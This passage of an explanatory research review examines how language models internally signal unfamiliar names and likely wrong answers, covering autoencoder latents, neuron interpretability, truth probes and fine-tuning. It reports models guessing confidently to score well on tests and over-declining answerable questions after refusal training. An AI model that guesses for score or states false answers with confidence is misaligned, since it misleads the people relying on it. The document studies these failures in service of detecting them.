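| Familiar name, English | 0 | 3 | 3 |
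| Unfamiliar name, English | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Familiar name, French | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar name, French | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Anyone who looked at what activates neuron A most would call it a French neuron. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, either neuron alone separates unfamiliar names from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.75. But the sum of their activations is always 5 for an unfamiliar name and 3 for a familiar one, so its AUROC is 1.0. The sum works here because the effects of language cancel exactly. Adding up many weak neurons can also help by averaging out their random variation.

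A model can hold more signals than it has dimensions if the signals are allowed to interfere slightly with one another. Researchers call this superposition. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, so measuring along one picks up only about 2% of a signal along the other. The interference stays small as long as few of the signals are active at once.

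### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe learns a direction from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns to rebuild a model's activity from as few parts as possible. The ones that Ferrando and colleagues used take the residual stream vector x at one token and compute

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

where the W and b terms are learned weights and constants. Each number in a is the activation of one latent, and there are many more latents than dimensions in x. JumpReLU turns any value below a learned threshold into zero and leaves larger values alone. With a threshold of 2, for example, 1.5 becomes 0 but 2.5 stays 2.5. Each row of W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

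‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second adds λ for each active latent. If activating one more latent reduces the squared error by 5, the total loss falls when λ is 3 but rises when λ is 7.

A latent of this kind is a direction in the residual stream. A single neuron could in principle produce the whole signal if its output weights pointed in that direction, so finding a clean direction is not enough to show that many neurons produce the signal together. Ferrando and colleagues didn't measure how much each neuron contributes to the direction they found.

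### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B for those facts. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect because a model can guess a city's country correctly, or know a film but not the particular facts in the database.

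They ran the autoencoders on the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown names is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of name. A latent that is active for 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 on players, but if its lowest score were 0.30, on songs, it would be ranked by that score. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The latents that best separated known from unknown names across all four types were also in the middle layers.

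The top latents respond to small changes in a name. The known-name latent was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name latent was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not have known.

| Model | Unknown-name latent active | Known-name latent active |
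|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The latents responded as expected, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-name latent missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of the songs may have appeared in the training data, and a new song can share its title with an old one.

An unfamiliar name is also an unexpected sequence of tokens, so the latents might only measure surprise. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text. The correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the token it was active on did not exceed 0.07 in any of the three models. They also found no substantial correlation with the entropy of the next token, which suggests that these latents carry different information from entropy neurons.

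### What the latents do to refusals and recall

To steer a model with a latent, one adds a multiple of its direction d to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

The researchers did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question. They also steered with ten random latents for comparison. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction brought refusals close to 100% for all four types, while adding the known-name direction slightly reduced them. The effects of these two directions were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals.

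These interventions are large, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If the two are at right angles, their sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original, and the added vector accounts for 80% of the sum's squared length. After normalisation, the original vector's contribution shrinks to about 45% of its usual size. The experiment shows that the direction can cause refusals, but at a strength the model may never reach by itself.

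Removing the direction is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The researchers changed the weights so that no neuron or attention head could add anything along the unknown-name direction:

W_new = W − (W · dᵀ) · d

Here d has length 1. If a neuron's output weights were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), the new weights would be (0, 4). Changing the weights this way greatly reduced refusals about unknown names. When a single neuron is silenced, others can supply the same signal, but this change blocks the signal from every neuron at once. Refusals also fell in Llama when the researchers removed its unknown-name direction.

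The directions also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts about it to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to known names, and the known-name direction increased their attention to unknown ones.

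Ferrando and colleagues compared each top latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the change in attention was significantly larger with the top latent than with the random one.

| Model | Known-name latent raises attention | Unknown-name latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

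The exception is the top unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 9B, which passed only one comparison. The second-ranked latent in that model passed nine.

So the unknown-name direction both signals that a name is unfamiliar and reduces how much the model retrieves about it. If it became active for a name the model knows something about, it could contribute to a wrong answer as well as to a refusal. The researchers didn't test this.

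When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a given name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name direction made "yes" less likely for known names, and steering with the known-name direction made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. The model's answers about its own knowledge therefore depend partly on these directions, but those answers are unreliable.

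### A latent that predicts wrong answers

Recognising a name and being right about it are different things, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that separate correct answers from errors. They used the chat versions of two models, left out every question the model declined, and read the activations after the question but before the answer. They ranked each latent by a t-statistic:

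t = (mean for correct answers − mean for errors) / √(variance_correct / n_correct + variance_error / n_error)

A large value, positive or negative, means the averages differ by much more than chance would explain. As before, a latent's rank depended on the type of name where it did worst.

In Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions about films, cities and songs. The results exclude basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them. With a cut-off chosen on separate data, the latent reached an F1 score of 72 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors caught. If half the answers were wrong, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 67, so the AUROC is more informative here.

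An AUROC of 0.73 is good for a single unit. It equals the lowest that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained on trivia with directions fitted to labelled answers, although the models and questions were different. The passages that activate the latent most are about missing information. In one, the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", and in another, a man's medical condition "was not disclosed". The latent seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown, and the model may apply that idea when it lacks an answer itself.

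The experiment doesn't compare the latent with a plain probe on the same activations. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe should do at least about as well on similar questions, because it can use any direction, including one close to the latent's. A latent is more likely to have an advantage when labels are scarce, because selecting from a fixed list is less likely to fit accidental patterns. People can also check what else activates the latent.

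Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, ran a related test that used neurons instead of latents and looked for harmful text instead of false answers. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same holds for false answers, using an interpretable unit would make a detector's warnings easier to understand but not more accurate.

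### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how such signals could combine to produce a refusal. It traced individual prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million learned units, or features.

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. Its response was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. One group of features pushed it towards naming a sport, but a second group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", outweighed the first. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model seems to treat every question as unanswerable by default unless something overrides this. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened the "can't answer"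 features, and seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

In the question about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activated a group of features for known names and known answers. This group suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

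When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper.

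An invented formula shows how this kind of mistake arises. Let k be how familiar a name is, from 0 to 1, and let the activation of the "can't answer" group be

c = max(0, 3 − 4k)

Suppose the model declines whenever c is above 1. For Batkin, k is 0 and c is 3, so it declines. For Jordan, k is 1 and c is 0, so it answers. If k is 0.6 for Karpathy, c is also 0.6, and the model answers even if it can't recall any of his papers. The formula depends on familiarity and has no term for whether the model can recall the particular fact.

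On this account, a hallucination happens when something suppresses the "can't answer" features, which is the reverse of a neuron that becomes active before a false answer. These features are active when the model declines and mostly inactive when it answers, whether the answer is true or false, so a search for units that become more active before false answers would probably miss them. The strength of the known-answer features could still be informative, since they were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but two prompts aren't enough to establish a pattern.

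The evidence is limited. The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The transcoder copies the model imperfectly, and some interventions failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

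A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a similar experiment with the Batkin question. Doubling the activation of features specific to Michael Jordan raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. This is weaker evidence for a general familiarity signal than the Haiku experiment, because features specific to Jordan may promote "basketball" directly, whereas the known-answer features in Haiku led to a sport unconnected with Jordan.

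### Single directions or groups?

Both studies found groups of units. Ferrando and colleagues identified several good latents in each layer, and their top-ranked one wasn't always the most effective, as in the attention results for Gemma 2 9B. In the Anthropic study, the "can't answer" and known-answer signals are each a cluster of features that the researchers grouped by hand. The number of units in a cluster also depends on the tool. A learned dictionary can split one concept into several specific features, so five features might reflect one mechanism. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that two distinct features may contribute to the same mechanism.

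The unknown-name latents respond at the end of the name, while the latent for missing information helps predict errors when measured at the end of the question. They also represent different things, and the missing-information latent was found in a different model. It would be a mistake to combine them into one "uncertainty direction" without checking that they rise and fall together.

Other work with learned features suggests that the signal involves larger groups. Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article by the Quebec AI institute about its own research, reports that models activate more "concept units" as their input gets closer to meaningless noise. The researchers used the pattern of these units in the middle layers to predict hallucinations, and reduced hallucinated content by suppressing some of the units. The article gives no figures, and its findings on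 noisy input may have little relevance to a clearly worded question about an obscure person.

The more serious problem is that the signals may track whether the model has information about a subject rather than whether its answer is correct. Dominik Hasek's name is familiar to Mistral 7B, so an unknown-name signal would probably not activate when the model gave the wrong number of Stanley Cups. In the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, the model similarly relies on what it has stored about the subject but gets the fact wrong. The Anthropic researchers also say it is unclear whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge or only makes a plausible guess based on which names appear.

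The latent for wrong answers is closer to a hallucination detector, because Ferrando and colleagues selected it using the model's own errors. But with an AUROC of 0.73, it misses many errors, and some of that score could still come from how obscure the films and songs are.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, as Bricken and colleagues explained in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

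In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the view that such neurons are arbitrary mixtures in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By this count, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies got very different results. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

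Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks even the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

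The 90% figure is a rough estimate that, according to Cammarata, depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. *Media Monitor* also reports two critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

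More systematic evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token to a few of its many small "expert" networks. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others. Another model, given a short written description of a neuron, could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

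*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also by Shone and Dunlap (2026), focuses on neurons' outputs. Because a neuron's output weights are fixed, it can have a consistent effect even when its inputs look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

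A network with readable neurons isn't necessarily simple. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts include neurons for everything involved in predicting a token, such as grammar and style, so they aren't estimates of how many neurons carry any one signal. Fewer can be enough for one narrow behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons could control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

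A direction and a single neuron can carry the same signal. A neuron's input weights define a direction, which it reads much as a linear probe does. If the residual stream contains a clean direction for unfamiliar names, one later neuron could read it and become an unfamiliar-name neuron, or several neurons could each read part of it alongside other information. Which happens depends on what was useful in training. The features that Anthropic found in Haiku don't show which happened there, because they aren't the model's own neurons.

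Whether the signal comes from one neuron or many may not matter much for monitoring, since a monitor can use either as long as it can read it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable components. One of the team's current priorities is to monitor models by inspecting their internal activity.

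### Why single-purpose neurons don't imply a hallucination neuron

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, some jobs may not have their own neuron. Similarly, most words have one main meaning, but not every idea has its own word.

A signal can be spread across many neurons even when none of them responds to anything else. For example, ten neurons might each become active for one kind of unfamiliar thing, such as unknown athletes, films or medicines, and for nothing else. If the ten kinds are equally common, each neuron is active for 10% of unfamiliar things and no familiar ones. It ranks those 10% correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. The sum of all ten has an AUROC of 1.0. Unlike neurons A and B, which were each mixed with language, these ten are easy to interpret, but they still have to be combined because each covers only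 part of the subject.

Neurons may be even more specialized in larger models. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model at different sizes, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If the same is true of unfamiliarity, a small model would be more likely than a large one to have a general neuron for it.

Facts also seem to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. You could inspect every one of them without finding one specific to that fact, let alone one that marks it as false.

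Falsehood is also harder to detect than most of the properties in these studies. When a model outputs the claim that Hasek won four Stanley Cups, its neurons for ice hockey, goaltenders and trophies may all respond just as they would if the number were right. A neuron could flag the error only if the model also had information that conflicts with "four", such as a weak memory of the right number. To detect falsehood in general, that neuron would have to respond to such conflicts in medicine and geography as well as sport.

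The recent work on neurons makes the idea easier to test. Researchers could apply the methods that Tigges and colleagues used to neuron 4146 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, one of the few that the H-neuron search selected repeatedly. These methods would show what activates the neuron in ordinary text, which later neurons use its output, and whether a short description predicts its behaviour. If that description were "unfamiliar names" or "the start of a short answer", it would explain how the neuron can help predict false answers without detecting falsehood.

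## Is the signal there before fine-tuning?

Base models already contain information about which statements are false and which names are unfamiliar, and most of that information remains after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to link this information to refusing and to train the model to say that it doesn't know. This is close to Karpathy's account, except that nobody has found a dedicated neuron for the signal in a base model.

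We need to ask separately whether a base model represents its own lack of knowledge, whether that representation makes it more likely to decline to answer, and whether it outputs a statement like "I don't know."

### What a base model already represents

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tracked a truth probe through the training of OLMo-3, a family of models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They used pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". Both statements have the same subject, so a probe that detected only unfamiliar subjects would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on a million labelled statements.

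| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training (10,000 or 15,000 steps) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the first stage of pre-training | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Final fine-tuned model | 0.904 | 0.938 |

In both models, over 90% of the improvement since the earliest of these checkpoints came before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made more difference when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, it raised the smaller model's AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.85. Fine-tuning may therefore mainly make an existing signal easier to find.

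Wu and Wei gave the models statements to read rather than testing them on errors the models made themselves. They also trained a new probe at each checkpoint, so the signal could have moved to different neurons between checkpoints without affecting the scores.

Du and colleagues tested whether the direction stays the same after fine-tuning. They found a truth direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used it to classify the activations of the fine-tuned versions. On each of six sets of statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the accuracy of a direction found in the fine-tuned model. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's direction was slightly more accurate (95.9% versus 94.7%).

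Probes trained separately on each version also perform similarly. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.951 in the base model and 0.959 in the instruction-tuned one. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a base version of Mistral 7B with one they had fine-tuned. At layer 24, their probes separated correct answers from confident errors with a score of 0.781 in the base model and 0.786 in the fine-tuned one. However, this test used 2,000 confident errors, and the base model made fewer than 200 in any of the paper's experiments. Most of the errors must therefore have come from other models, so the result shows that the base model's activations reflect errors in text it reads, but not necessarily in its own answers.

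The evidence is weaker for errors that a base model is about to make. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026) trained probes on multiple-choice questions, using the last layer's activations before the model had written anything. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 for the Llama base models and from 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruction-tuned models. The second range also includes Qwen models, so the average gap between matching base and instruction-tuned versions, 0.08, is a fairer comparison.

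Part of this gap may arise because instruction-tuned models usually begin a short reply with the answer, while base models often write filler first. Letting the model write one token raised the base models' scores by 0.030 on average and the tuned models' by only 0.005. That is too little to close the gap, so fine-tuning probably also moves some information about the coming answer earlier.

Transfer also depends on the task. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes experiments that translate one model's activations into another's, so that a probe trained on the first can work on the second. Probes for correctness on TruthfulQA transferred in every direction between base and fine-tuned models when the translation was learned partly from TruthfulQA prompts. With a general-purpose translation, probes for correctness on ARC, a set of school science questions, transferred poorly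 into base models.

### Does the transfer point to particular neurons?

Gao and colleagues argue that H-neurons emerge during pre-training. They applied sparse probes trained on six fine-tuned models to the matching base models, without retraining the probes. To make the base models answer questions instead of continuing the text, they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the model at the first line break. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, because fine-tuning can shift activations overall and make the old cut-off useless.

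The probes beat chance in all six base models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. This is good evidence that information about errors is present before fine-tuning and that the selected neurons carry some of it. The test did not include questions about invented things, which is the case in Karpathy's lecture.

The researchers also measured how much fine-tuning had changed each neuron's weights. For the input and output weights separately, they calculated

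change = 1 − cos(weights before, weights after)

They put the two values on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so an average neuron has a rank of 0.5. The H-neurons in Mistral Small 24B averaged about 0.97, among the least changed in the model. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. The difference from ordinary neurons there is significant but may be small.

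As with the entropy neurons, similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. This measure also leaves out the gate weights, which help determine a neuron's activation.

Neither result shows that the neurons have a special role in the base model. Suppose 1,000 neurons carry the signal in a base model, fine-tuning barely changes any of them, and a search of the fine-tuned model selects 20. Those 20 will predict errors in the base model too, and their weights will have hardly changed, but the same would be true of the other 980.

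Gao and colleagues compared the transferred probes with guessing, but not with probes on random neurons. The missing comparison matters because probes on random neurons also beat chance on TriviaQA in the fine-tuned models. A stronger test would repeat the search on the base model and check whether it finds the same neurons. Even a perfect match would show only where the signal can be read in the base model, not whether the neurons affect its output, because Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons only in fine-tuned models.

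### How the signal becomes connected to refusing

Latents provide stronger evidence that the signal predates fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 and selected the latents for known and unknown names from the base models' activations. The unknown-name direction also produced refusals in the chat models. Fine-tuning can't have influenced their selection, so the direction must already have distinguished unfamiliar names in the base models.

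Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gave an existing mechanism a new use. To reduce hallucinations, Google had trained the chat models on examples that encourage refusals, which could have connected the direction to refusing. But the researchers counted refusals only in the chat models, so their experiment doesn't show whether the connection was absent in the base model or present but too weak to notice.

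Autoencoders trained on base models often work on the fine-tuned versions, but not always. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which base autoencoders reconstructed chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse in three model families, and did badly on the first Gemma 2B. The features that carried over were also active in different patterns. The unknown-name direction could therefore survive fine-tuning but respond to different names.

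Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that the truth direction is already connected to some words in base models. They showed Llama 3.1 8B four statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then asked it to label a fifth. Adding or subtracting the truth direction moved the base model's label 61% to 83% of the way to complete certainty in the opposite answer. If this direction represents truth, the base model can already use it to choose a word, as long as the prompt shows the format. But the researchers measured the direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the label, so it may partly represent the word the model is about to write.

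They also compared directions for refusing harmful requests, which changed much more. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B began its replies to harmless requests with a refusal phrase such as "I can't".

| Version of the model | No intervention | Base model's refusal direction added | Own refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 85% | 100% |
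| Instruction-tuned | 0% | 8% | 100% |

The base model already had a direction that could produce refusals, but that direction had little effect in the instruction-tuned model. Training evidently changed how the direction was connected to refusing, at least for harmful requests. Admitting ignorance may work differently, because a model can refuse to explain how to make a bomb whether or not it could give correct instructions.

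*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) supports the view that fine-tuning creates something new. The method learns a single dictionary of latents for a base model and its chat version, then identifies those that belong to only one model. The chat-only latents include one that is active when the model lacks access to information, one for when the user's message is missing information, and two for when the user gives false information.

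A latent that is new in the chat model can still depend on a signal from the base model. One of the false-information latents is more active on chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. It may collect information from earlier in the conversation and make it available when the model starts to answer. In Karpathy's terms, such a latent could be part of the new wiring rather than the original neuron. Researchers could test this by removing the base model's direction from the chat model and checking whether the new latent still becomes active.

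### Learning to say "I don't know"

Pretraining does little to teach a base model to admit ignorance. The model learns to continue text, and a written question is usually followed by an answer, since people who don't know the answer tend not to reply. A few examples in the prompt can show the model how to say "I don't know", but it has to infer from them when to do so.

Developers can teach the habit directly with the remedy Karpathy describes. In Meta's version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model itself wrote the questions from passages in the pre-training text and judged its own answers against those passages. The developers wanted the model to "know what it knows" rather than learn new facts.

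Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone doesn't make models express uncertainty well. Training on about 1,000 answers marked right or wrong was enough to produce uncertainty estimates that outperformed the alternatives. Learning so much from so few examples would be difficult if the model didn't already have relevant information. But the best results required adjusting the model's internal features as well as training a classifier on them. So the base model probably has much of the information, but a simple probe can't use all of it.

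Cheang and colleagues found that such training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports the same trade-off after testing several fine-tuning methods on equal numbers of answerable questions and questions with false premises or invented concepts. The method that declined the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, because it declined more of the answerable ones.

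A model can also express ignorance indirectly by being less specific, for example by naming a country when it can't identify the town. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that models rarely do this. Their activations distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the models favored specific answers for both, even for invented names.

A model's stated confidence leaves out some of what a probe can read from its activations. Kumaran and colleagues call it a "partial, lossy readout" of an internal signal. They studied cases where Gemma 3 27B changed its answer after a second look. A probe on the activations after the first answer predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of the model's stated confidence and other outward signs scored 0.475. The probe's advantage is modest, and its score is not much better than the 0.5 expected from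 guessing.

### Why fine-tuning can make false answers more confident

Fine-tuning can also make models more confident in their mistakes. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the base model was well calibrated and that later training made its calibration worse.

Huang and colleagues followed this change through the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to favour the better of two replies, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the other two.

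| Checkpoint | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitation | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, partly because the model gave about four times as many confident answers and partly because a larger share of them were wrong. The base model got 4% of its confident answers wrong, about as expected at a confidence of 95% or more, and the final model got 13% wrong.

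Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the weights rather than to the chat template. Their figures for three other pairs of models support this less clearly. When they gave the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning is still responsible, because it taught the models how to respond to the template, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the prompt format.

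Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in cases where a model gave the correct answer a substantial probability but began its response with a wrong one. The base models gave the wrong first token a probability of about 0.3 at every size. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, that probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest.

Huang and colleagues' probes worked about as well after fine-tuning as before, so the internal signal was still there. Fine-tuning mainly changed how the model turned its internal state into an answer. A base model and its fine-tuned version could therefore have the same error-detecting neurons but very different rates of confident hallucination.

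### The incentive to guess

A model may guess even if it has a perfect internal measure of uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who use these scores to choose or train models will tend to get models that guess.

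Their proposed solution is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, guessing then earns

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score from guessing is positive only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing and should decline to answer.

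The same paper argues that some errors begin in pre-training, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from general patterns. Gao and colleagues present their results on base models as evidence for this theory. The results are compatible with the theory, but it covers error rates, not neurons. Guessing would be rewarded just as much in a model whose uncertainty was spread across the whole network.

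Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers the rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

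We can't infer anything about the models' neurons from these figures. Two models could have an identical uncertainty neuron but decline to answer above different activation thresholds. In this example, the neuron's activations follow one bell curve on questions the models would get right and another on questions they would get wrong, with the second averaging two standard deviations higher.

| | Would-be errors that the model answers anyway | Would-be correct answers that it declines to give |
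|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 59% | 1% |
| Low threshold | 4% | 40% |

The neuron is equally informative in both models, with an AUROC of 0.92. Fine-tuning could produce the whole difference in guessing rate by moving the threshold. A low guessing rate could also come from a better signal, or from a signal spread over many neurons. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Repeating one test throughout training

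Applying the same probe and the same intervention at every stage of training would settle the question. Suitable models already exist. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps, and 20 from the first stage of OLMo-3 7B's pre-training. Wu and Wei's work on OLMo-3 also covers the later stages, but it uses only probes.

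Researchers would first need to sort the questions again at each checkpoint, because a model learns facts as it trains. A question it gets wrong at step 10,000 may be easy by the end of training. No checkpoint could answer questions about a fixed set of invented names. Every prompt should include the same few examples, some answering and some saying "I don't know", so that even a base model has a way to decline.

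They would then search for H-neurons separately at each checkpoint and test each selection at all the others. This would avoid the main weakness of Gao and colleagues' comparison, which started only from the fine-tuned models. At each checkpoint they would also raise and lower the selected neurons, and measure the change in the model's preference for starting with "I don't know" over starting with an answer. Random neurons and close substitutes would serve as controls. The possible explanations predict different results:

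| Explanation | Selected neurons in the base model | Effect of changing them in the base model | Effect after fine-tuning |
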